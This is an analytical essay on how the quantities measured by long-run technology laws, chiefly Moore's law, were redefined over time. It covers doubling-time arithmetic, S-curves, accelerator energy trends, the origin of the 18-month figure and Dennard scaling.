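# Changes of metric in long-run technology trends, from Moore's law to AI scaling

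## What a technology law measures, and how the measure can change

A technology law is an observed regularity in how fast a technology improves, not a law of nature, so it can stop holding in any year. The best known is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, the engineer who predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. Other laws describe how much data fits on a hard drive, how much calculation a computer does per unit of energy, or how fast the largest supercomputers run.

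A chip, or integrated circuit, is a flat piece of silicon on which a manufacturer builds many electronic components and the wires between them together. The most important component is the transistor, a tiny switch. Circuits of transistors carry out calculations and store data. Before chips, people wired separate components together by hand on a board. Moore's employer, Fairchild Semiconductor, announced the first silicon integrated circuit in 1961, with four transistors. By 2015 manufacturers could economically put more than 10 billion on one chip, according to the chip-printing specialist Chris Mack in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*.

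A technology law's metric is the quantity someone plots to show progress, such as transistors per chip. Several technology laws are reputed to have held without a break for decades, although the metric or the technology behind it changed along the way and only the name stayed the same. Mack writes that the meaning of Moore's law has changed repeatedly and is still changing. People now claim similar continuity for AI, saying that progress kept its pace after developers shifted effort from pretraining (teaching a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection) towards reinforcement learning (rewarding it for successful answers or actions).

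Mollick (2006) describes a loop in which companies turn the predictions of Moore's law into production goals, and reaching those goals strengthens the law's standing as a measure of progress. He considers the praise for the law unwarranted given its actual performance. If engineers aim at a curve, its regularity is partly their own work. That doesn't invalidate the curve, but it gives the industry a reason to keep the name when the original quantity stops following the curve.

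### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year. If it grows by a fraction g each year, its doubling time in years is T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm, and over t years it multiplies by 2^(t/T). For a falling price, the doubling time is the time the price takes to halve.

Many technologies improve in roughly this way over the long term, a pattern that *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) calls the Generalized Moore's Law. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites improvement rates from 3.1% to 65% a year, which the formula converts to doubling times of about 23 years and just under 17 months.

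Small differences in doubling time lead to enormous differences in growth over time. Tuomi, a sharp critic of Moore's law, works this out for transistor counts in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*. Doubling every year gives 1,024 times as many transistors after a decade, doubling every two years gives 32 times, and doubling every three years gives about 10 times (Tuomi's text has nine). Over the four decades for which people often claimed the law had held, doubling every year gives about 100 million times as many transistors per chip as doubling every three years. Both paths are exponential, so saying that growth is still exponential is a much weaker claim than saying that it is still on trend.

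When one quantity is the product of two others, its growth rate is the sum of theirs, and the reciprocal of its doubling time is the sum of the reciprocals of theirs: 1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) counts transistors both per chip and per square millimetre on the leading Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. The count per chip doubled every 14 months in an early phase and every 25 months later, while the count per area doubled every 17 months and then every 33. Chip area doubled every 8.3 years, which, by the reciprocal rule, accounts for nearly all of the difference. Both series are correct, but the per-chip series combines two kinds of progress, smaller transistors and larger pieces of silicon, so the statement "transistors double every so many months" is ambiguous unless it specifies per chip or per area.

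Charts of such trends normally use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Exponential growth then makes a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A change of pace is easy to see as a bend, provided the chart plots the same quantity throughout. The logarithmic scale also makes individual deviations look small. On a chart that spans twelve orders of magnitude, a point that is off by a factor of two sits about 2.5% of the chart's height from the line.

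### S-curves and their envelope

Any one technology tends to improve slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. Muir, Li and colleagues (2016), in *The real cost of sequencing*, call these phases development, expansion and maturity, when the technology reaches its own limits. On a chart with linear axes, the curve is S-shaped. The usual formula is the logistic curve, K / (1 + e^(−r(t−τ))), where K is the ceiling, τ is the year the technology reaches half of it, and r is the initial growth rate. Far below K, the curve is nearly exponential, so early data alone can't show whether a ceiling is coming. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes (ln 81)/r years.

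A series of S-curves can still form a long exponential trend. Suppose each new technology raises the ceiling tenfold and takes over nine years after the last one did. The tops of the curves then fall on a straight line on a logarithmic chart. This line, called the envelope, has a doubling time of 9 × ln 2 / ln 10, or about 2.7 years (33 months). Burg and Ausubel found nearly this pattern in transistor density. They identified six waves, averaging nine years each, in which density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then stayed almost flat for at least three. When they fit a plain exponential to the years after 1973, they also get a doubling time of about 33 months.

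The preference for waves rests on a statistical score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters, with lower scores being better. The two-phase exponential scored −26, a curve of two waves −40 and the curve of six waves −46. Most of the improvement comes from moving to two waves, and a six-wave curve, with three adjustable numbers per wave, has a lot of freedom to fit about fifty years of data from two related companies. It seems safer to say that the growth came in bursts than that there were exactly six.

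Hard drives are a clearer example because the technologies have names and dates. Muir and colleagues attribute the near-yearly doubling of storage density over two and a half decades to five successive technologies, each with its own S-curve. A new technology can also improve faster than the earlier trend. The cost of reading DNA fell at about the pace of Moore's law until 2008, when a new generation of sequencing machines took over. The price of one human genome then fell from $340,000 to $4,200 by 2015, halving about every 13 months.

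The arithmetic of a trend does not guarantee that the next technology will arrive on time, and growth can slow when it is late. This happened with particle accelerators, which drive particles to high energies so that physicists can study their collisions. M. Stanley Livingston, who helped to build the first cyclotron, plotted the energy of each new machine against its starting year. *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve* (beamjockey, 2009) quotes his observation that "the envelope of the points is remarkably close to a straight line". Energy rose tenfold every six years. By 1983 the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky was warning that this growth had depended on a succession of technologies, each of which reached its practical limit. In his paper *From Accelerators to Storage Rings to ?* (Panofsky, 1983), the line for machines that collide electrons with positrons extends to 2.6 TeV (trillion electronvolts)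 in 2000. *High-energy Particle Colliders* (Shiltsev, 2014) still listed electron–positron machines of 0.5 and 3 TeV as proposals. Collision energy had risen tenfold per decade until the early 1990s, and then its growth slowed considerably.

Panofsky also warns against trusting the limits of one technology too far. Near the end of the Second World War, Luis Alvarez argued that all future proton accelerators would be linear, because the cost of a cyclotron rose with the cube of its energy, while the cost of his linear accelerator rose only in proportion to its energy. Designers of circular machines then found new ways to hold the beam together, and the cost rule no longer applied.

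### Three ways for a trend to continue

People say that a trend "continued" in three quite different situations.

In the simplest case, the same metric keeps rising for the same kind of product. Treating this as one trend needs little defence as long as the definitions stay fixed, but keeping them fixed is harder than it sounds. Tuomi points out that a 16-kilobit memory chip belongs in 1976 if chips are dated by when customers could first get them, and in 1983 if they are dated by when shipments peaked. With a two-year doubling time, that seven-year gap is a factor of about eleven in the metric. An analyst can use either dating rule but has to apply it to every chip.

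Sometimes a new technology takes over and the metric stays the same. Joining the two trends into one curve is called stitching, and it is legitimate when the metric captures what users wanted from both technologies and means the same thing for each. For particle accelerators, this requires a conversion. Older machines fired a beam at a stationary target, while colliders fire two beams at each other, which makes far better use of the energy. Chart-makers therefore convert each collider's energy to the beam energy that a stationary-target machine would need for an equally energetic collision. At its design energy, the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European laboratory, produces proton collisions of 14 TeV, which convert to nearly 100,000 TeV, according to a correction to the chart in Symmetry's *Livingston plot*.

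The conversion is sound, but it changes the slope. Converted energy rises with the square of collision energy, so the rise of about 33-fold per decade that Palmer's *High Energy Colliders* reports on the converted scale corresponds to less than sixfold per decade in collision energy. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) plotted the machines on three metrics, including collision energy, and found no jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress on any of them. That supports joining the machines into one trend, although all three series come from a single chart and share its selection of machines.

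The remaining situation is metric redefinition, in which the law keeps its name but the quantity it measures changes. This can be reasonable. Moore's prediction counted all components, and many early chips had more resistors than transistors. Later designs needed few components other than transistors, so Mack regards the transistor count as the more useful measure from then on. Benchmarks, the standard programs used to compare computers, also need replacing. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that a benchmark result helps a customer only if the tests are close enough to the customer's actual work, and that work changes. A redefinition goes wrong when someone uses the new quantity to claim that the old trend never broke. Accelerator physicists could have made this claim using luminosity, which sets the collision rate. While growth in energy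 slowed, some new colliders ran at much lower energies to produce more collisions, and luminosity improved by more than six orders of magnitude in fifty years. Shiltsev reports luminosity and energy as separate quantities, so the slowdown remains visible.

### The overlap test

Statisticians who compile price indices meet this problem whenever a shop replaces an old model with a new one. The IMF's *Missing Prices and Quality Adjustment* gives the principle that prices should be compared like with like. One remedy is to price both models in the same period and treat the gap between them as a difference in quality. If the two were never on sale together, the new model's earlier price can be estimated, as in an example from the European Commission (2021). Product A costs 50 in one month and is replaced the next month by product B at 58, apparently a 16% rise. Comparable products went up 9.92%,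 so B would have cost about 52.76 a month earlier. The statistician counts the 5.5% difference between 50 and 52.76 as better quality and only the 9.92% as inflation. This method assumes that B's price would have risen at the same rate as the prices of comparable products.

The overlap test for technology trends uses the same idea. Before joining two trends, an analyst measures the old and new technologies by one metric over a common period. When a metric is redefined, the analyst calculates the old and new metrics for the same products over a common period and checks whether they grow at the same rate.

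Some computers have been measured in more than one way, which makes it possible to link the measures. *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s/60s/70s* (2023), a post on the software blog The Shape of Code, draws on four early methods of estimating performance. Together they cover 1,111 different machines, and any two of them share around 20% of their systems. For newer machines, the same blog's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) uses computers with scores on both an old and a new version of SPEC, a common benchmark suite, to map one scale onto the other. The mapping is accurate only if the two sets of scores correlate strongly. The combined scale shows a bend around 2007 that separate charts could easily have hidden.

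Without an overlap between metrics, the result can depend heavily on which one is chosen. Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimates that computing has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard.

### A break that nobody reports

A redefinition can hide a slowdown even when every number is correct. In a hypothetical line of chips, the transistor count doubles every two years for 40 years. Speed, the number of steps each transistor takes per second, also doubles every two years, but only for the first 20 years, then stops increasing. The product of the two is a crude measure of what a chip can do.

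| Year | Transistor count | Speed | Count × speed | Old trend of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2^20 (about 1 million) | 2^20 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 1,024 | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 2^30 |
| 40 | 2^20 | 1,024 | 2^30 (about 1.1 billion) | 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) |

By the reciprocal rule, the product doubles every year at first. From year 20 it doubles every two years, and by year 40 it is a factor of 1,024 below its old trend. Someone who quotes the product for the first 20 years and the count for the next 20 can say that the chip "kept doubling" without reporting a break. A listener will catch the switch by asking for the doubling time, which went from one year to two, or by running an overlap test on the first 20 years, when the product grew about a million-fold and the count only about a thousand-fold.

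A switch from speed to count is harder to catch. The two grow at the same rate for the first 20 years, so they pass the overlap test. The doubling time never changes, so the chart is a straight line throughout. Only someone who keeps measuring speed after year 20 finds that speed has stopped growing.

When people describe a technology law as unbroken, readers need to know more than whether the points fall on a line. They need to know what was measured before and after the metric changed, who changed it, and whether that person needed the law to continue. They also need to know whether the old metric slowed down or merely went out of fashion, and whether anyone has calculated the new metric for the old years.

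## Moore's law from the cheapest chip to the most complex chip, 1965 to 1995

Moore's law began as a claim about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to make each component as cheaply as possible. A simple chip costs roughly the same to make however many components it has, so adding components lowers the cost of each one. But more components also take up more silicon, so random defects spoil more of the chips and the yield, the share of chips that work, falls. Past a certain size, the spoiled chips cost more than the added components save. A graph of cost per component against components per chip is therefore U-shaped, and its lowest point is where each component costs least.

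The number of components that gives the lowest cost per component rises as manufacturing improves, and a simplified model (not Moore's own) shows why. Suppose a chip costs C and carries n components, and a fraction Y(n) of chips work. Each working component then costs C / (n × Y(n)). If defects occur at random and every component has the same small probability 1/N of a defect, the yield Y(n) is about e^(−n/N). Cost per component is lowest at n = N, where about 37% of the chips work. Halving the risk per component, through cleaner production or smaller parts, doubles the number of components at which this minimum occurs.

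Many potential customers in 1965 thought yields would always be too low for this. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalls that only 10% to 20% of the transistors of the day worked. His critics argued that a chip with eight transistors would therefore work with a probability of 0.2 to the eighth power, which is fewer than three chips in a million. They were wrong because, as Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum, a defect takes up space and can ruin several neighbouring transistors at once. A chip with eight transistors therefore works about as often as a single transistor does.

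### Five points and a cost curve

Tuomi reads Moore's cost curves as showing that cost per component was lowest at about 10 components per chip in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. From these curves, Moore expected the lowest-cost number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component. Moore then plotted five devices by year and component count, found that the count had doubled about every year, and extended the line for a decade, to 65,000 components in 1975.

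Moore didn't name the devices on his 1965 graph. David Laws, a curator at the Computer History Museum, worked out what they probably were from a memo and a 1967 photograph. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* gives their component counts. The last two devices in the table came too late for the graph, but they appear in the same photograph, taken by a colleague for one of Moore's talks.

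| Year | Fairchild device | Components | Yearly doubling from 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | Half-shift register | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop (stores one bit) | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 | 64 |
| 1966 | Shift register | 125 | 128 |
| 1967 | Gate array | 264 (estimate) | 256 |

Every device is within about 13% of the line. Laws inferred the 1963 entry, because the photograph shows a 33-component chip for that year but the height of Moore's point fits an 18-component one. All the devices came from Fairchild, Moore's employer. The first is a single transistor, not an integrated circuit, and the 1965 chip was still in the laboratory. Dropping the transistor doesn't change the pace, because going from 7 components to 58 in three years is also a doubling every year.

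A bigger problem is that Moore treated two series as one. Tuomi points out that Moore began with cost curves, then switched to existing chips and presented them as the cheapest ones. By Tuomi's readings, the cost minimum rose from 10 to 50 components in three years, a doubling every 15.5 months. At that pace, the cheapest chip of 1975 would have had about 10,700 components, a sixth of Moore's figure. Two rounded readings from a graph can't establish the true rate, but they show that Moore based his figure on existing chips, although it was meant to describe the cost minimum.

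The forecast also assumed that design would cost almost nothing per chip. Moore discussed this in a few sentences, remarking that large systems might be cheaper to build from smaller, separately packaged functions. He saw no physical obstacle. At 1965 dimensions, 65,000 components would fit into a quarter of a square inch if the wiring between them took up no space.

### The 1975 revision

Moore (1975) told a conference of engineers in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* that complexity had roughly doubled every year since the first chips. His graph, labelled "complex integrated circuits", no longer used the cost minimum from 1965. The metric had become the component count of the most complex chips that manufacturers could sell.

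Tuomi thinks Moore changed the metric implicitly, and Moore's later accounts support this. In a recollection reproduced in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore describes his 1965 forecast as one about the most complex circuits on the market, which is the 1975 metric. An overlap test would need both the component count with the lowest cost per component and the highest component count for the same years, but the 1975 paper contains no cost curves.

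Moore's main aim in 1975 was to explain where the growth had come from. He divided it into three factors for the period since 1959:

- Chip area had grown about 20-fold.
- Finer lines and narrower spaces between them had raised density about 32-fold.
- The two together explained a 640-fold increase, while yearly doubling over 16 years required about 65,000-fold. Moore credited the missing factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mainly the squeezing out of unused space between components.

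So reducing the wasted space that he had assumed away in 1965 turned out to be the largest source of growth. But the contribution of cleverness is a remainder, and its size depends entirely on the component count of the last chip on the graph. That chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD) memory that Intel, which Moore had co-founded in 1968, had not yet released. A CCD passes electric charge from cell to cell, so it needs no contacts inside the array. Moore's text lists the chip at 16,384 bits. Tuomi notes that the graph places it at about 32,000 components, and that the calculation requires about 64,000. Decades later Moore remembered a 32-kilobit chip.

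| Components on the last chip | Doublings since 1959 | Average doubling time | Factor left for cleverness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 14 | 13.7 months | 26 |
| 32,768 | 15 | 12.8 months | 51 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 12 months | 102 |

The middle row is probably closest to the truth. Mack also puts the chip at about 32,000 components, and the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports nine doublings in the decade to 1975, where Moore had predicted ten. Tuomi calls the arithmetic a "logical hat-trick", which is fair to say of the cleverness factor. The forecast itself holds up better, because a miss by a factor of two, or even four, is small for a prediction of thousandfold growth.

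Moore based his forecast for the next ten years on this breakdown. CCD memories were already so tightly packed that cleverness could increase complexity at most another fourfold. Growth would then depend on larger chips and finer lines, which had multiplied complexity 640-fold in 16 years, a doubling every 21 months. Moore rounded this to two years. He knew Intel was developing larger CCD memories and thought they would keep the yearly doubling going for a few more years, so he expected the new rate to begin by the end of the decade.

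Moore had expected charge-coupled device (CCD) memories to help sustain yearly doubling after 1975, but they turned out to be very sensitive to radiation. A single alpha particle from the packaging material could wipe out several bits. Intel sold one CCD memory for a few months and never introduced another. Growth slowed to a doubling every two years immediately, instead of over five years as Moore had expected. Had yearly doubling lasted until 1980, the most complex chip that year would have had almost six times as many components as it would with two-year doubling from 1975.

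Tuomi reads the revision as an announcement that progress was slowing. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who forecasts technology from long exponential curves, treats it as a correction to Moore's first estimate. If Kurzweil is right, component counts should already have been doubling every two years from 1965 to 1975, and the leading chip of 1975 should have had about 2,000 components. Even the lowest count for the CCD is eight times that. Tuomi's reading also fits the speech, in which Moore said that the old rate had held and gave a reason why it would stop. Burg and Ausubel's counts per chip fit it too, since they show a slower second phase. Kurzweil's reading fits processors better, though Moore had not plotted processors. Intel's 8080, which Tuomi dates to 1975, had 4,500 transistors, and growing from 64 components to 4,500 in ten years means doubling about every 20 months.

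Moore's timing also protected the law's reputation. Mollick points out that Moore announced the new slope as a forecast, before the old one had visibly failed, so readers credited him with foresight. Some of that foresight came from knowing what was in the laboratories a year or two before customers did. Mollick doesn't accuse Moore of inflating his record. Moore told Mollick that nobody had been planning a business around the numbers.

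### The missing years and Noyce's label

The 1975 graph has four points from the early 1960s and a cluster from the early 1970s, but none for 1965 to 1968. Moore explained in a 1979 paper that it had been hard to find any product from those years whose complexity came close to the potential limit. He was plotting what factories could make, so he left out chips that fell well short of it.

Moore also explained why the products lagged. More complex chips needed more outside connections, but the packages of the time could hold only a limited number of wires. Dividing large systems into chips also produced hundreds of specialized parts, each sold in quantities too small to recover its design cost. Moore admitted that the industry had not solved these problems but had got around them with calculators and memory chips. Calculators needed only about four chips and sold in huge numbers, while memory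 chips were easy to design and widely useful.

Selecting the points this way is defensible for a graph of the manufacturing frontier, but the line is then useless as evidence about chips in general. Mollick believes the omitted points would have fallen below the line, though he says he couldn't find exact counts for the most complex chips of those years. But EEJournal gives counts of 125 and about 264 components for Fairchild's chips of 1966 and 1967, and yearly doubling gives 128 and 256. On these figures, Moore could have plotted two more points almost exactly on his line. He may have left them out because he had a higher limit in mind by 1979, or because he didn't count a gate array, whose buyers choose how to connect it, as a finished product. The two chips don't prove that the trend was smooth, because Fairchild's staff picked them to illustrate it.

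In 1977, Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, brought the graph to a much larger audience through articles in *Science* and *Scientific American*. He used Moore's 1975 graph without adding newer chips, but relabeled it "circuit complexity versus time of introduction". This removed the word "complex", which had told readers that Moore had selected his chips. Anyone who saw Noyce's version would think that chips in general had followed one line for almost 20 years.

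A graph in Moore's 1979 paper shows that this impression was wrong. It plots Intel's chips from 1977 and 1978, and according to Tuomi, most of them are one, two or even three orders of magnitude below the line, which Moore by then called a limit. Noyce's articles were also among the first to use the name "Moore's law", which Moore credits to Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech. Mollick thinks these articles established the popular idea of an accurate, universal law, though he concedes that his evidence is circumstantial. He notes that in 1981 an industry analyst described the *Scientific American* article as perhaps the most famous statement on microelectronics.

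### Memory chips and processors

The kind of chip used to track Moore's law also changed. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main working memory of a computer, consists of one small cell repeated thousands of times. Engineers can design it quickly and pack it tightly, so DRAMs became the natural choice for tracking the most complex chips. Microprocessors are harder to design and less dense, and they fell below the curve. Mollick writes that by the early 1980s people took the law to be about DRAM density. People began to include processors again as their market grew, and when Moore reviewed the record in 1995, he plotted only DRAMs and processors.

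Moore's law is much easier to test on a single product. Mollick collected 43 DRAM chips from five generations, sold from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, and plotted transistors per square millimetre against the year of volume production. An exponential curve with a doubling time of about 26 months explains 76% of the variation. He also gives the growth as 31% a year, which matches that doubling time only if compounded continuously. The ordinary annual growth rate is about 38%.

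The fit is good evidence of steady progress in one product over nearly two decades. It is weaker evidence for Moore's law as Moore stated it, because the metric is now density, which excludes the growth in chip area that Moore had always included. Mack gives a doubling time of about 18 months for components per memory chip. By the reciprocal rule, this agrees with the fitted doubling time for density if chip area doubled about every five years.

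The 26-month figure was also calculated after the fact. Moore had predicted only a doubling time of around two years, so any rate near that would have counted as his law. Mollick acknowledges this, and he finds the accuracy unsurprising because people attached the label to trends they had already seen. He is impressed that the same rate lasted for almost two decades, when earlier versions had lasted only a few years each.

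Mack divides the history by what manufacturers were trying to achieve. In Moore's Law 1.0 they scaled up, putting more components on each chip, first to replace separate parts and then to build things like the microprocessor. In Moore's Law 2.0 they scaled down, making transistors smaller and cheaper even when the number per chip stayed the same. He sees the change in how engineers named each generation of manufacturing. In the 1980s they named it after the memory chip it produced, and by the early 1990s after the size of the features on the chip. The two phases overlap, since makers of the largest graphics processors were still scaling up when Mack wrote in 2015.

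Mack uses "Moore's Law 3.0" to mean combining sensors and other non-logic parts with ordinary chips, as in a phone camera. He says that it has no regular, predictable road map. Since no quantity is supposed to double, there is no trend to plot or test, and calling it a version of Moore's law is a very loose use of the name.

### Tuomi and Kurzweil on processor counts

Tuomi makes the most sweeping claim against Moore's law, that it never held. He starts with the 1965 forecast of 65,000 components on a chip in 1975. No chip had that many by then. The CCD had fewer, and Intel withdrew it so quickly that it probably wasn't the cheapest chip per component either. This is a sound test of the 1965 wording, but the shortfall is small compared with the growth in components over the decade.

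He then fits three exponential trends to the transistor counts of Intel's processors, using every model up to the Pentium III and Celeron families. The doubling times are about 22 months in the first decade, about 33 months after the 80386 family, and about 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. He also tests the popular 18-month version, which Moore never proposed. Starting from 2,250 transistors in 1971, doubling every 18 months gives a count about 1.4 billion higher than the 42 million transistors of the Pentium 4 in 2000. Doubling every two years gives a count only about 10 million too high.

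Kurzweil replied that Tuomi had mixed low-end chips in with the leading ones, and that transistor counts had doubled 13 times in 26 years, exactly once every two years. Tuomi's own endpoints give nearly the same rate. Growth from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000 is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one every 24.5 months.

Both men's numbers can be right because they track different chips. Intel sold the Pentium II in 18 variants, and a run of models with the same transistor count flattens a fitted line even if the best chip keeps improving. The 1975 version of Moore's law is about the most complex chip, so those models don't belong in the sample and Kurzweil's objection holds. The 54-month doubling time then reflects how Intel filled out its product range more than what its factories could do.

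Kurzweil's method of counting doublings between two endpoints doesn't show how uneven growth was between them. If growth had followed a steady doubling every two years, the Pentium II of 1997 would have had about two and a half times as many transistors as it did.

Processors caught up largely by incorporating cache, a small, fast memory that had partly sat on separate chips. Tuomi gives the example of the Celeron, which went from 7.5 million to 19 million transistors within a couple of months in 1998 when Intel added on-chip cache. Most of the Pentium 4's 42 million transistors were also cache. Cache makes a processor faster, but these products had become part processor and part memory chip. Counting only the logic transistors would show how much of the two-year pace came from adding cache.

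Tuomi's evidence is decisive against a regular 18-month doubling of transistor counts. It does not refute a doubling every two years, on average, for Intel's leading processors. Neither man tests the law of 1965, because neither calculates which chip was cheapest per component in any year. (They also disagree about Kurzweil's century-long curve of computing power, which doesn't depend on transistor counts.)

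### How the forecast became an industry target

Mollick attributes the steady pace after the mid-1970s mainly to competition from Japan. Until then the industry was fragmented, and firms made many kinds of chip with at least 11 families of circuits. When the few firms able to make the next chip ran late, the whole generation arrived late. By about 1980 most of the industry had settled on the same basic manufacturing processes, and DRAM had become a huge market in which one company's chip could replace another's.

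Standard products let newcomers enter the market. From 1976 to 1979 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran a joint research programme with Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and Mitsubishi. The government paid $250 million, about 40% of the cost.

For the 64-kilobit DRAM, most American firms tried to get ahead by using new techniques that would also work for the 256-kilobit generation, and ran into delays. Japanese firms improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. The only American firms to keep up were Motorola and Texas Instruments, which redesigned their chips quickly and at enormous cost. By 1983 Japanese companies held three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

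Mollick argues that competition pushes memory-chip firms towards a common pace. The first firm to sell a new chip builds up volume while it has few competitors, and its costs fall as volume grows. Latecomers have higher costs but still have to match the falling prices. A firm therefore loses money if it moves too slowly, and also if it attempts too large an advance and is delayed. By the mid-1980s people in the industry were calling the common pace Moore's law.

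Competition helps explain why firms would move together, since those that fall behind lose out, but by itself it doesn't explain why they settled on 26 months. Mollick also relies heavily on a single generation of chips, and he lists other influences that he doesn't analyse, including the industry's published roadmaps and the alliance between Microsoft and Intel.

Tuomi rejects altogether the idea that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. He attributes the growth to unusual economic conditions, above all a long period in which supply determined development and the needs of end users mattered little. Intel's history shows how those conditions could fail. In the slump of 1984 and 1985, it had a one-megabit DRAM ready, but making it in volume would have required $400 million in new factories with no prospect of profit. Intel left the DRAM business, so Moore's law as a target wasn't enough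 to keep Moore's own company in the market that defined the law.

Moore himself came to agree that the trend was a self-fulfilling prophecy. He recalls that at first nobody in the industry analysed the pace. Later, firms noticed the pattern and tried to continue it, and the industry's roadmap made a new generation of manufacturing every three years a formal goal. Once everyone knew the schedule, companies tried to beat it and moved to a new generation every two years. Moore calls this a strong example of awareness driving the industry. The target therefore did not fix the rate of progress, since firms sped up to beat it.

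## Processor speed before and after clock rates stopped rising

Moore's law of 1975 concerns how many components fit on a chip, not how fast a computer runs. By the 1990s, however, many people took it to mean that processor performance doubles every 18 months. In *Keynote Transcript*, Moore (2003) attributed the 18-month figure to David House, an Intel colleague, who started from the two-year doubling of components and concluded that performance would grow a little faster.

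### How two years became 18 months

House's inference depends on transistors becoming faster as well as more numerous. A processor works in steps, and its clock rate is the number of steps per second. If performance is the transistor count times the clock rate, and the count doubles every two years and the clock rate every six, then performance doubles 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 times a year, or once every 18 months. Six years is plausible because Moore said in the same speech that the industry had for many years halved the dimensions of its components about every six years, and a transistor half the size can switch about twice as fast. The result matches House's 18 months, though he may not have calculated it this way.

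Tuomi rejects this explanation of the 18-month figure because people already quoted 18 months in the 1980s, when clock rates were rising slowly. But his own data support the explanation. They show the clock rate of desktop computers rising about fourfold in the first decade, or doubling every five years. Combined with a two-year doubling of transistors, that gives a doubling time of 17 months.

The multiplication is the weaker step, because doubling the transistors doesn't make one program run twice as fast. Under Pollack's Rule, an empirical regularity, the gain is about 40%. With that correction, performance doubles only every 29 months on the same inputs. Actual growth was faster because clock rates almost doubled every two years in the 1990s. In Moore's data for Intel processors from 1971 to 2003, performance grew about 50% a year, doubling roughly every 20 months. House's estimate was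 slightly optimistic, and the difference compounded to a factor of about four over the 32 years.

Microprocessor Report (2004) instead attributes the 18-month figure to people simply splitting the difference between Moore's 12 months and his later 24. Moore's account is better evidence, since he worked with House. But 18 months also had some basis in transistor counts, at least for memory chips. In Semiconductor Digest's interview *Moore's Law extended*, Moore said of the number of transistors on a chip that "for a while we were doubling every 18 months".

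The 18-month figure had several sources, and writers soon confused them. In *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*, Kanellos (2003) reported Moore as saying that House had spoken of computer performance, while eWeek's report of the same speech had House speaking of transistor counts. Tuomi found the mistake in more influential sources. In April 2002 Intel's website claimed that Moore's 1965 paper had predicted a doubling of transistors every 18 months, although another Intel page gives 24 months. The 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the industry's shared plan, defined the law as an 18-month doubling of components but used a three-year doubling for its own near-term microprocessor forecasts. The economists Jovanovic and Rousseau attributed the 18 months to Moore's 1965 paper, and DeLong applied it to circuit density. A US government page, *Extending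 Moore's Law*, treats "computer processing power, or the number of transistors on a chip" as one quantity.

Other writers restated Moore's law as a claim that the price of computing power halves every 18 months. Studies available around 1990 showed quality-adjusted prices falling by 20% to 30% a year. Tuomi converts these rates to halving times of 45 and 32 months, but he uses the formula for growth instead of decline. The correct times are 37 and 23 months, which are still too slow for the claim. For the late 1990s, whether the claim holds depends on the price index. Tuomi cites one estimate that desktop computer prices fell 41% a year, halving in 16 months, and another that personal computer prices fell 17% a year, halving in 45 months.

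### Dennard scaling

Wikipedia's *Moore's law* adds to House's inference the condition that power consumption doesn't increase, though most retellings omit this condition. For decades, engineers could aim to avoid increasing power consumption because of a rule named after IBM engineer Robert Dennard.

A transistor switches on when electric charge builds up on its gate, a small electrode on top of a thin insulating layer. The gate therefore behaves as a capacitor, a component that stores charge. If it has capacitance C and the chip runs at voltage V, each on-off cycle uses energy of about CV². A transistor that switches f times a second uses power

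P = C × V² × f.

Dennard's rule is to shrink every dimension of the transistor by a factor k, including the thickness of the insulator, and to lower the voltage by k as well. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same, and the rest follows in steps:

1. Capacitance is proportional to the gate's area divided by the insulator's thickness. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so C falls by k.
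2. The current through the transistor is proportional to its width over its length, to the capacitance per unit of gate area, and to V². Width over length doesn't change, capacitance per area rises by k and V² falls by k², so the current falls by k.
3. The switching time is the charge on the gate, C × V, divided by the current. The charge falls by k² and the current by k, so the transistor switches k times faster and f can rise by k.
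4. Power per transistor becomes (C/k) × (V/k)² × (kf), which is P/k².
5. The transistor takes up 1/k² of its old area, so k² transistors now fit in the space of one, and power per unit of area is unchanged.

In a typical manufacturing generation, k was about 1.4, so the same area of silicon held twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times as fast, without producing more heat. Each operation also used less energy, which is why energy efficiency improved so quickly. The rule works only if the voltage falls with each generation, and the table shows what happens when it can't.

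| Factor of change per generation | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed, clock rate still rises | Voltage and clock rate fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/k | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage | 1/k | 1 | 1 |
| Clock rate | k | k | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 | 1/k |
| Transistors per area | k² | k² | k² |
| Power per area | 1 | k² | k |
| Power per area if k = 1.4 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

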